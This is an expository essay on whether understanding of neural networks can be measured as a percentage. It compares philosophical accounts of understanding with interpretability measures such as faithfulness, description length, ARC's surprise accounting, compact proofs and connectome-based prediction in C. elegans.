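Kelp doesn't say how to combine completeness with connection, and the choice can change who ranks higher. Suppose Ana scores 90% for completeness and 0% for connection, and Ben scores 5% and 60%. Ana ranks higher if we average the two scores (45% to 32.5%), but Ben ranks higher if we multiply them (3% to 0%). Multiplying fits the litmus example better, since a person with complete but wholly unconnected knowledge would score 0%.

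Kelp also argues against Khalifa's view, from an earlier paper, that ideal understanding is knowing the best explanation. A student might learn the correct explanation of why objects fall with the same acceleration whatever their mass, then hear Aristotle's rival account and be unable to choose between them. Galileo's thought experiment would help her by showing that Aristotle's account contradicts itself. If heavy stones fell faster, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down, yet the pair should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone because it weighs more. She would then understand the phenomenon better, even though she knows the same explanation as before. Similarly, a proof that a network's weights could not hold a memorised list of answers would improve our understanding of the network without explaining any of the answers.

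### What-if questions and foreseeable consequences

James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock compare explanations by the range of "what if things had been different" questions they let us answer. Van Bree uses such questions to judge whether someone has understood a mechanism, because people's sense of insight is unreliable.

Counting the questions each person can answer doesn't work, because the result depends on which questions we include. We could ask Ben how removing any subset of his 50 neurons would affect the choice of name, which makes about 10^15 questions. We could ask Ana whether each of her 900 neurons would be active on each of a billion texts, which makes about 10^12. Ben is ahead by a factor of roughly a thousand, but with ten trillion texts Ana would overtake him. If we ask only about the network's answers, Ben is far ahead, because Ana can say almost nothing about them.

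Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks propose a different test. As Kelp reports it, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. Ben passes this test for how the network chooses between names if he can see, without running the network, that repeating both names should disrupt that choice. Neither of the two people being compared has a theory of the whole network, so both fail the test for the whole network and it doesn't rank them.

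Kelp thinks this is too demanding, because Galileo's thought experiment improves a person's understanding without giving her a theory of gravity. He also rejects the idea that understanding always requires an ability. He argues that a being who knew everything but could not draw inferences would still understand everything.

The account in *Explicating objectual understanding* is more favorable to Ana because it allows for understanding that consists purely of classification. How well a person committed to a theory understands depends on how well she can use the theory, how well it fits the facts and how well justified her commitment is. Ana might have better evidence and Ben a more usable theory, in which case neither would be ahead on all three.

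| Account | What counts | Who understands the choice of names better? | Who understands the network better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa | Correct explanations and their relations | Ben | No clear answer |
| Kelp | Closeness to complete, connected knowledge | Ben | Depends on how the two are combined |
| Woodward and Hitchcock | What-if questions answered | Ben | Depends on which questions matter |
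| De Regt and Dieks | Foreseeing a theory's consequences | Ben | Neither understands it |
| *Explicating objectual understanding* | Use, fit with the facts and justification | Ben | No clear answer |

### Relevant and irrelevant detail

Khalifa counts a more detailed grasp as a more complete one, but philosophers disagree about whether more detail makes a better explanation. Mechanists hold that explaining a phenomenon means describing the parts responsible for it, what they do and how they are organised. Critics object that a perfect explanation would then list every molecule. Carl Craver and David Kaplan replied in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that details improve an explanation only if they make a difference to the phenomenon being explained. By this standard, Ana's label for a neuron that plays no part in choosing names adds nothing to an explanation of that choice, and neither does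 a record of every activation to ten decimal places.

Some critics go further and argue that leaving out even relevant details can improve an explanation. Khalifa and colleagues discuss one disputed case, the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Neurons connected to the same neuron tend to be connected to each other, and a few long-range links keep the path between any two neurons short. Scientists use this pattern to explain why information spreads through the worm's nervous system fairly efficiently. The same pattern would explain efficient spread in a network with quite different parts. A list of every connection would include details that affect how signals spread in the worm, but a reader could easily miss the pattern among them.

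Mechanists either deny that the pattern in such cases explains anything by itself or treat it as a shortened description of a mechanism. There is a similar disagreement about Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the electrical pulse in a neuron. Its equations predicted properties of the pulse, but Hodgkin and Huxley pointed out that the equations lacked a physical basis. A mechanistic explanation adds, for example, that the voltage rises before it falls partly because sodium channels open faster than potassium channels.

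If every relevant detail improved understanding, the description with the most relevant detail would rank highest. But if leaving out details can help, the best description may depend on the question. Van Bree accepts that any mechanism can be broken down into smaller ones, but argues that a mechanism described at the scale of brain regions is valid in its own right.

### Marr's three levels

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and the rules it uses to transform them. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those rules.

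For example, one program might find the largest number in a list by going through it and remembering the largest so far. Another might compare the numbers in pairs, then compare the winners, as in a knockout tournament. Both compute the same thing, and an engineer could build a machine to run either one from silicon or gears. So someone can know what a program computes without knowing its algorithm, or know the algorithm without knowing what the machine is made of.

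van Bree argues that describing a neural mechanism requires both the algorithm and the parts. In one of his examples, a monkey watches moving dots and looks left or right to report their direction. One group of neurons responds to leftward motion and another to rightward motion. Neurons in a different area add up the difference over time, and the monkey moves its eyes when the total reaches a threshold. Here researchers know the rules, which are to subtract, add up and compare with a threshold, and they have recorded neurons whose activity follows them.

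Much research stops before this point. Van Bree distinguishes four stages: finding that activity in a region correlates with a task, showing that interfering with the region disrupts the task, working out the order in which regions contribute, and explaining how the parts of those regions carry out the task. These stages give researchers a rough way to report progress without a percentage, although they may skip some stages or take them in another order.

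*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that people already know essentially everything about an artificial network at the implementation level. Anyone with the weights could therefore claim to understand 100% of that level. Ana's labels describe what the neurons represent, which is part of the algorithmic level, but she doesn't know the rules that turn one representation into another. Ben knows some of those rules. The schoolchild who can add knows what an adding network computes, but nothing about the other two levels.

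### Understanding the code that trains a network

Suppose a third researcher, Cara, wrote the program that trained Ana and Ben's network. She may know nothing about any particular neuron, but she knows the network's architecture (how its parts are arranged), its objective (what training rewards) and its learning rule (how training changes the weights).

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019) that people can hope to understand how a network is set up and trained. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They conjectured that the brain is similar, and that its rules of development and learning may be far easier to understand than the connections and responses those rules produce.

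Kelp's ideal can include Cara's knowledge. He divides the facts about a thing into its "description", such as what it is made of, and its "story", which is its place in relation to other things. Cara knows part of the network's story, which can explain puzzling facts about the finished network, such as why one of Cammarata's neurons responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself".

But the code alone doesn't determine what the network learns. If Cara ran the same program on records of chess games, the resulting network could not choose between Mary and John, though she would understand the code equally well. To know why the network gives a particular answer, she would also have to know what it learned from the training text, and she cannot survey billions of words or billions of weights. Her account is better suited to explaining what networks trained in this way have in common.

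### Faithfulness to a network's own steps

The disagreement about levels would matter less if there were one correct account of what happens inside a network, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue there is. They reason that a network that performs well on new data must have learned regularities from its training data, and that training builds a structure inside the network that uses these regularities to compute answers. They call an ideal account of how this structure produces the network's behaviour its "ur-explanation". On this view, the explanation already exists in the network, and researchers are trying to extract it.

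Ayonrinde and Jaburi then define explanatory faithfulness as the extent to which the activations an explanation predicts at each layer match the network's real ones, over a given set of data. Suppose a network receives 3 and 4, adds them to get 7 in its first layer, and doubles the result to get 14 in its second. The explanation "add, then double" predicts 7 and then 14. The explanation "double each number, then add" predicts 6 and 8 in the first layer and 14 in the second. Both explanations give the right output, which makes them behaviourally faithful in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, but only "add, then double" also matches the activations in the first layer.

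The definition of explanatory faithfulness is useful for comparing Ana and Ben, because Ben's account of how the network chooses a name could be scored, while Ana has no sequence of steps to score. But it leaves much for the researcher to decide. Someone has to translate an explanation in words, such as "discard the repeated name", into activations before it predicts any. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that a sufficiently complicated translation can make any correct algorithm fit. Faithfulness also can't be the only requirement, because a copy of the network matches every activation.

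People also have to be able to grasp the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a network might use "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms. Their "weak principle of explanatory optimism" is the conjecture that humans can nevertheless understand most of a network's important behaviour. They don't argue that it is true, and they leave to future work how to quantify understanding "most" of a model's behaviour.

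### Choosing the parts

Matching a network layer by layer assumes that its layers correspond to the steps of its computation. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that this need not be true. The network that adds and then doubles could get the same result in a single layer by multiplying each input by 2 and adding the products, without ever computing the intermediate 7.

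Gauderis and colleagues base their own account on compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole follows from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. If researchers divide a network badly, they may describe every part perfectly and still be unable to explain the whole. For example, a network might name an animal and its colour, with every component contributing to both. A list of the components would not show that the network does two separate jobs. Researchers can sometimes rewrite such a network so that one part names the animal and another the colour, without changing its answers. Among explanations that are faithful enough, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest.

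They test an explanation one part at a time. From the explanation alone, someone must be able to reconstruct what the part does:

difference between the real part and the reconstructed part ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest error the person will accept. If a part multiplies its input by 2.1, the explanation "it doubles its input" is off by 1 when the input is 10, so the explanation passes if ε is 1 and fails if ε is 0.5. Whoever runs the test must also choose how to measure the error and which inputs to use, and Gauderis and colleagues accept that faithfulness depends on these choices.

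If every reconstruction is exact, putting them together reproduces the whole network. But small errors can build up from part to part, as the losses did in Redwood's test of induction heads, so a researcher who accepts small errors still has to test the combined reconstruction.

Gauderis and colleagues call an interpretation complete when every part has an explanation, which suggests measuring understanding by the share of parts explained. But rewriting the network changes its parts, so that share can change too. Ana has labels for 900 of her 1,000 neurons, or 90%. If someone rewrote those neurons as 40 components, her labels would not automatically explain 90% of the components.

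### Three premises against a single percentage

These difficulties suggest an argument that no single percentage can measure how much of a system someone understands:

1. A percentage needs a fixed total, and understanding has none.
2. It needs a common unit, and the things a person grasps in understanding a system have none.
3. The parts must add up, and understanding of the parts doesn't.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the first premise with a remark by Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. Guaranteeing that a model is safe requires a more precise explanation than steering it roughly does. At the highest precision, an explanation would include a lot of noise.

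The best objection is that people measure other things whose totals depend on a choice. The length of a coastline depends on the length of the ruler, but geographers can compare two coastlines by using the same ruler for both. Researchers could likewise agree on a target, a set of texts and a level of precision. The objection refutes the premise as stated, but there would still be many percentages understood, one for each agreement.

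The second premise depends on cases like Ana and Ben's, in which one person has more labels and the other knows more relations. Van Bree suggests a unit that might cover both. He would rank each mechanism by how much variation in behaviour researchers can account for by manipulating its parts. In the experiment with moving dots, researchers could stimulate the neurons for leftward motion and measure how far the monkey's choices shift. The measure works for both large and small mechanisms, although he warns that a single study gives only an uncertain estimate.

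But the size of the effect measures how important a mechanism is, not how well anyone understands it. Ben may know every step of a mechanism that accounts for 5% of the variation, while someone else has a vague idea of one that accounts for 40%. To compare them, we would still have to decide how much a vague idea should count. Other possible units are the length of an explanation and the number of correct predictions it allows.

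The third premise is the hardest to answer, because parts of a network interact. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two detectors is on, and each detector is on half the time, independently of the other. Someone who understands only one detector can do no better than guess the output, but someone who understands both can predict it perfectly. In a second network, both detectors always respond to the same thing and either can produce the output, so understanding one is enough to predict every output.

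The standard way to make such contributions add up to 100% is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each part contributes over all the orders in which the parts could be added. In the first network, whichever detector comes first contributes nothing and the second contributes everything, so each gets 50%. In the second network, whichever comes first contributes everything and the other nothing, so each again gets 50%. A person who understands one detector therefore scores 50% in both networks, even though she can only guess the first network's answers but can predict all of the second's.

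## Can understanding be measured by how short an explanation is?

Ana's labels and Ben's circuit have no common unit, but anyone can write both of them down and count the bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argued in 2019 that to understand something is to compress it, so that a person understands a subject better if she can recover more of it from a shorter description. Statisticians already had a similar rule for choosing between theories, called the minimum description length principle:

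total cost = length of the explanation + length of what it leaves unexplained

The best explanation is the one with the lowest total of its own length plus the bits needed to record whatever it leaves unexplained. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and every answer is "yes". Without an explanation, each answer has to be recorded separately, which takes 1,000 bits. A lookup table leaves nothing unexplained, but the table takes 1,000 bits. An explanation that takes 60 bits to write down and makes every answer certain has a total of 60 bits.

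An explanation that only partly predicts the data can still shorten the description. An outcome to which the explanation gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to record, so an unlikely outcome takes more bits than an expected one. If a 30-bit reason makes each "yes" 90% likely, recording the 1,000 answers takes another 152 bits, for a total of 182.

The rule also addresses the copy objection by counting the copy's length. A copy of a network with 32 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, leaves nothing unexplained but is 512 billion bits long. The copy still has some value as an explanation, because a list of everything the network might output would be even longer. But any shorter explanation that works equally well is better.

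In the first example, however, a compression program would store the answers as "yes, 1,000 times", which is shorter than the 60-bit reason but doesn't explain why the answers are yes. A measure of understanding therefore has to exclude descriptions that only state the pattern they are supposed to explain.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Jacob Hilton works, has proposed a way to do this. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* asks how surprising a fact about a network still is to someone who has the explanation:

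total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first part counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on. Anything true of every network of the same kind adds nothing to the count, and finding out which of two equally likely possibilities holds adds one bit. "Yes, 1,000 times" therefore counts as 1,000 bits, because without a further reason the only way to establish it is to check all 1,000 answers, and each check that happens to come out "yes" adds a bit.

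ARC's worked example is a circuit made of logic gates. An AND gate outputs "true" if both its inputs are true, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The same eight inputs feed the top and bottom halves of the circuit, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
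|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three-quarters of the time, so knowing that the final gate is an OR makes the result much less surprising. The arrangement of NOT gates makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of "true" from 75% to about 78%. The last pattern is that the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half, so one of them must be true and the output is always "true".

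ARC judges whether a better explanation might exist by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the fact. Choosing one candidate out of eight takes 3 bits of optimization, and training a network amounts to making many such choices. In the example, someone chose the top half at random and then worked out the bottom half from it, so there is no further structure to find. ARC considers a fact fully understood when the total surprise matches the amount of optimization.

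Bits therefore give us a common unit, and the amount of optimization gives us a total. We can even calculate a percentage, counting 256 bits as 0% and 23 bits as 100%. Noticing the final OR gate removes about 149 of the 233 removable bits, or 64%. Noticing the NOT gates as well adds only 0.03 percentage points, although that pattern accounts for 15 of the 23 bits in the full explanation. The pattern removes almost no bits until someone notices the ANDs and ORs too. So we still face the third difficulty, that understanding of the parts doesn't add up.

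Total surprise can also be used to decide when a lookup table is an acceptable explanation. If a network has memorised a list of arbitrary facts, such as telephone numbers, there may be no explanation of its answers with less total surprise than the list. ARC would then accept the list as good enough. If the network works out some of the answers by a general rule, an explanation that uses the rule should have less total surprise than the list.

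### The length of a feature description

A sparse autoencoder's features can be scored in bits as well. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. For each token, the sender transmits which features are active and how strongly, and the friend uses the decoder to rebuild the activations. The message for one token takes at most about:

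bits per token = active features × (bits for each feature's strength + log₂ of the number of features)

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify a feature, which is about 14.6 when there are 25,000 to choose from. An existing autoencoder for GPT-2 had 25,000 features, with 65 active on an average token. If each active feature's strength takes another 7 bits, describing the token takes 65 × 21.6, or about 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits.

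This comparison slightly favors the autoencoder, because the autoencoder explains only 93% of the variance. The comparison also omits the decoder, which the friend needs only once. The decoder contains 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each, so the features take fewer bits in total only after about 39,000 tokens.

The same formula shows the problem with making features as sparse as possible. The extreme case is the lookup table that Gao and colleagues described, here with one feature for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues report that it needs 13,993 bits per token. Their formula gives about 2,006, and they seem to have multiplied by the 7 bits for strength instead of adding them. The real autoencoder needs fewer bits than either figure, and the lookup table would also need a decoder with more than 10^600 entries.

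They then trained autoencoders of various sizes on pictures of handwritten digits and compared those that reconstructed the pictures equally well. When many features were active, each looked like a dot or a small fragment. When very few were active, they looked like whole digits copied from the data. The autoencoder with the shortest description had an intermediate number of active features, which looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging because the researchers hadn't built in the fact that people draw digits in strokes. But they judged by eye that strokes were more meaningful, and handwritten digits are far simpler than language.

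Description length also gives a rule for when a feature should split. Suppose two features are independently active on 10% of tokens each. An autoencoder can keep these two or use three: one for the first alone, one for the second alone, and one for both together. The split always lowers the average number of active features, so training that rewards sparsity favours it. But recording which features are on takes 0.95 bits per token with three features, compared with 0.94 with two. If the original features nearly always occur together, say on 9% of tokens, the three take only 0.60 bits, so the split shortens the description.

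Ayonrinde and colleagues think a good explanation must be short and must also let a person understand each feature without knowing which others are active. Otherwise someone studying 25,000 features would have more than 300 million pairs to consider. A description of the activations that relied on all those interactions would be a worse explanation, even if it were shorter.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

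In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues measure an explanation by what it lets someone prove. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLPs, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The networks' method was easy to describe. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give the next smaller number, then copies whatever it attends to, so the network nearly always outputs the largest number. Copying works less well for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of cases.

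To turn this account into a proof, the researchers wrote programs that take a network's weights and calculate a percentage below which its accuracy cannot fall. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They wrote 102 such programs, which use the explanation to different degrees. The results below are averages over the 151 networks, with operations rounded to the nearest power of 2:

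| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers and separate parts of the network by their worst cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for parts that vary together | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first proof needs no understanding because the program tries all 16.8 million possible inputs. The second relies on attention taking a weighted average of the numbers. If the network is right on 12, 50, 12, 20 and on 31, 50, 31, 20, along with a few similar inputs, it must also be right on 12, 50, 31, 20. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points.

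The last two rows show how knowing more about a network can improve a guarantee without lengthening the proof. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10 when a certain number is small and 0 when it is large, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately treats the number as large in the first part and small in the second, so it guarantees a total of only 0. If we know that the second part depends mainly on the same number, we can add its average effect to the first part before taking the worst case. A correction of this kind raised the guarantee from 35% to 70%.

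Gross and colleagues consistently found that shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. They also estimated how many free numbers each proof left unexplained. The count fell from about a billion for the brute-force proof to about 16,000 for the second and 8,000 or fewer for the shortest, so the shorter proofs did use more understanding. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. In one set of proofs, the explanation treated attention as depending only on the size of a number, and the networks for which this was nearly true got the strongest guarantees.

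We might therefore measure a person's understanding by the best guarantee she can prove with a given amount of calculation. This score has an advantage over a circuit's faithfulness because it covers every input and doesn't depend on a choice of ablation. A proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out takes whatever value would make the network perform worst.

### Small errors in a proof

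Assuming the worst is also the method's main weakness. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small contributions to an answer, each of which may raise or lower it by 1. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 10. But a proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it shows that the contributions don't all go in the same direction.

Gross and colleagues had this problem with attention. The table that determines how much attention each number gets is the product of four smaller tables of weights. They could replace the whole product with a simple approximation with little error. But when they approximated the smaller tables first and allowed for the worst way the errors could combine, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing. Multiplying out the tables would have solved the problem, but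 that is the long calculation they were trying to avoid.

They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. ARC, which funded the work, goes further and considers proofs about large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. Mathematicians have the same difficulty with the digits of π. About a tenth of them seem to be zeros, as we would expect if they were random, but nobody has proved it.

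ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which assume that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation. They give a best guess instead of a guarantee, and the guess may change when someone finds more structure. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote one for the network that picks the largest number. It roughly follows the second proof but estimates the errors where the proof assumes the worst, and its result is much closer to the network's real accuracy.

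Other researchers have kept using proofs and applied them more widely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, however the researcher found it. A program takes the weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's performance. A better explanation lets the program guarantee a higher minimum or finish sooner. Two more groups had used the approach by then.

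### Estimates compared with sampling

Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on another test, described in its *Competing with sampling*. Researchers usually estimate how often a network does something by running it on random inputs and counting. ARC asks whether reasoning from the network's structure could give an estimate at least as accurate with the same amount of computation.

If a network is right 95.3% of the time, running it on 10,000 random inputs will typically estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, which is the standard error. An estimate calculated from the network's structure passes if it is as close as that on average and takes no longer to calculate than the 10,000 runs. The method has to do this well across many networks or many questions, so one lucky guess isn't enough.

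ARC requires the estimate to be "mechanistic". It doesn't define the term formally but gives an example. Suppose a network's known structure suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that it probably outputs 1 on nearly all inputs. A mechanistic method may count those 100 outputs but must keep its original estimate for all the other inputs until it has a structural reason to change it. Without this requirement, a method could pass the test by sampling.

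An explanation could also pass by stating the answer. To prevent this, ARC asks many randomly chosen questions about the same network and limits the explanation to roughly the size of the network. A copy of the network would fit within this limit but wouldn't help, because the method already has the weights and still has to derive the answers from them.

ARC cares about this test because some of the most important behaviours may be too rare to sample. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent things happen, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is one in 10^18, which is too small to estimate by running the model on random inputs. Someone who knew the three were independent could estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the results. In a later overview, ARC describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause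 a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the same problem, reports that methods that look inside a model can estimate the probability of very unlikely outputs better than simple sampling can.

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate the average output of a network with random weights without running it. The method starts with statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, and uses the weights to calculate how these change at each layer. For wide networks, its estimates were more accurate than those from sampling, in theory and in practice. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve on the method's estimates.

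Random networks are a natural place to begin because it is nearly right to assume that their parts are unrelated. Training creates relations between the parts, and people want to understand those relations. By late 2025, ARC had reported only partial progress on trained networks, in the case of two layers of weights where only the second layer was trained.

### Ten parameters and 432 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC published them as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand large models completely. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

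The networks the researchers studied longest receive a list of numbers and have to give the position of the second largest. The simplest handles two numbers with two neurons and ten parameters, and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Its output follows a different simple formula in each of six regions of possible inputs. The researchers counted 14 bits for checking the signs of all the parameters and the sizes of four of them, and 4 bits for checking which of two coefficients was larger in four of the regions. In each of the other two regions, the coefficients had to be equal to within about one part in 2,000, a coincidence they counted as 11 bits. The total is 40 bits.

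From those facts they could calculate the error rate almost exactly, which left hardly any surprise. Training probably had to make the two coefficients nearly equal, so about 40 bits of optimization seems plausible, and ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. But the explanation amounts to checking every region in turn, and the number of regions grows exponentially with network depth. For the 32-parameter network, which handles three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, the researchers had to use approximate symmetries to keep the explanation short.

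The network they could not fully explain has 16 neurons and 432 parameters. It reads ten numbers one at a time and is right 95.3% of the time. They still learned a good deal about it. One neuron holds the largest number seen up to the previous step, and another holds how much the latest number has raised that maximum. After 3, 1 and 5, for example, the first neuron's value is about 3 and the second's is about 2. Three more neurons help calculate the largest number with one of the inputs left out. This is useful because when the largest input is left out, the result is the second largest.

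The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 neurons, and they could not match most of them to neurons in the trained network. The other 11 neurons of the trained network have too many connections to separate in the same way. Most importantly, the researchers could not derive the 95.3% from what they knew. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate that figure as accurately as sampling does, and full understanding would be even harder.

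This standard may be too strict for some purposes. To derive an accuracy of 95.3%, the researchers have to explain the 4.7% of cases where the network fails, and those failures may come from many small accidents of training. Someone who knew how the network usually finds the second-largest number would understand it well in the ordinary sense, even without knowing how often it fails. But someone who wants to rule out a rare catastrophe needs to understand the failures most of all.

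These results give context for Hilton's estimate of less than 0.01%, although the press accounts don't connect the two. If understanding a network means explaining its accuracy in as few bits as training put into it, ARC had achieved this for a network with ten parameters and probably for one with 32, but not for one with 432, and large language models have billions.

### Whose language, and whose understanding?

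The length of an explanation depends on the language it is written in. "Colorado" is a short label for a reader who has heard of Colorado, but anyone else needs a definition first. The number of bits ARC counts for an explanation depends on similar assumptions. Noticing that a gate is an OR counts as 1 bit if ANDs and ORs are equally common. If three in four gates were ORs, it would count as 0.4 bits, and noticing an AND would count as 2.

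Mathematicians have partly answered this objection. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the languages. If the translator takes 10,000 bits, the choice of language hardly matters for a description that runs to billions of bits, but it matters a great deal for a 40-bit explanation of a ten-parameter network. The objection is therefore strongest for the tiny systems on which the measure has worked so far.

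A short description can also be hard to follow. Compressing a book into a zip file makes it shorter but unreadable. Cara's training program is a worse case. If a program also generates the training data, then Cara's code, that program and the starting random number reproduce every weight exactly. For a large enough network, this is far shorter than the weights, but Cara still can't say how the network works. Her explanation would score very well on plain description length but not on surprise accounting, because she can only run the network and see that it happens to get the answers right.

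Gauderis and colleagues try to include the reader in the cost. They divide the length of an explanation into the cost of describing a network's parts and connections, and the cost of relating those parts to ideas that the reader already has. Rewriting a network in a more compact form improves the explanation only if:

bits saved in describing the network ≥ bits added in interpreting its parts

If a rewrite saves 500 bits but produces unfamiliar parts that take 700 more bits to explain, the reader is worse off. Nobody can directly measure how much extra explanation the parts need, because it varies from reader to reader. Gauderis and colleagues suggest a code that gives the shortest descriptions to the kinds of parts people are expected to find easiest, such as those with few connections. Shorter descriptions would then tend to be easier to understand, but only to the extent that those expectations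 are right.

ARC writes that its explanations may be as large as the network and "as incomprehensible to a human", because an algorithm will use them rather than a person. According to Khalifa's and Kelp's accounts, a person who had such an explanation but couldn't follow it would understand very little. She might still learn from the algorithm how likely the network was to fail.

All the results above come from small systems or from small parts of larger ones. The description lengths for GPT-2 cover the activations at one layer, the proofs cover networks with one attention head, and ARC's best estimates cover networks with random weights. None of these groups tested its measure on a brain. Surprise accounting and compact proofs would be especially hard to apply to one, because both start from a complete list of a network's connections and their strengths.

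The older two-part rule needs only recordings and a model. Du and colleagues came close to using it for mouse V1 when they kept removing filters from their networks as long as the score stayed about the same. To calculate the total, they would also have to add the length of everything the model left unexplained, including noise. Noise can't be compressed, so the total could stay high even for a neuron that scientists understood perfectly.

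## Can understanding be measured by what it lets people predict and change?

People usually want to understand a brain or a network for a practical reason, such as treating an illness or stopping a language model from misleading its users. We could therefore judge an explanation by how useful it is, rather than by how complete or short it is. A useful explanation would help someone predict what the system will do in an untried case, or choose a change to the system that will have the effect she wants, better than she could without it.

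Researchers can apply this test to brains as well as artificial networks. Biologists have mapped the neural connections in a worm and a fruit fly and have tested how much those maps let them predict.

### The worm's wiring and its signals

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of most of its wiring since 1986. Such a map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect and how many synapses (points of contact) join them. If the map were enough to understand the worm's nervous system, it should at least predict which neurons respond when someone activates one.

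In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and recorded the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs (6%), the recorded neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

The researchers then simulated the same experiment with a model based on the wiring. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome and estimated from gene expression whether it excites or inhibits. Pairs of neurons with a strong predicted response tended to have stronger real responses. Over all pairs, however, the model's explained variance was below zero, which means its predictions were worse than always guessing the average response.

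The fit was still poor when the researchers adjusted the strengths and signs of the existing connections to match their measurements. One reason is that a neuron can also release molecules, such as neuropeptides, that drift to cells it has no synapse with. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly, but their responses were weak or absent in mutant worms that have trouble releasing such molecules. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way.

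Some of the disagreement may come from wrong assumptions in the model, for instance about timing. The worms were also immobilized and came from a strain much less active than ordinary worms. But many directly connected pairs showed no response, and that observation doesn't depend on the model.

Their table of measured responses predicted which neurons tend to be active together in unstimulated worms better than either the synapse counts or the wiring model did. Yet the table explains less than the wiring model, since it records that one neuron excites another but not the route the signal takes.

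Later studies compare their models with these measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) compares simulated and measured response maps for a small group of neurons that control movement. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) reports that the groups of neurons in its wiring-based model differ from those in the measured map, although the two sets of neurons don't match well enough for a direct comparison.

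### What it would take to reverse engineer a worm

*The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring each neuron's input-output function, the rule that gives its activity from the activity of every cell that influences it. The wiring doesn't show these functions. To find them, researchers have to stimulate neurons, singly and in combination, and record all the others. Watching a worm behave isn't enough, because neurons with quite different properties can produce the same behaviour.

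One of their suggestions is to breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of responding to light, so that a flash activates about two random neurons per worm. They estimate that one automated setup could test about 50,000 worms a year. Each neuron would then be active in about 330 worms, which is plenty to measure its average effect. But each pair would be active together in only about two worms, and most sets of three would never be active together. If neurons combine their inputs in complicated ways, the project would need many setups or good guesses about which combinations matter.

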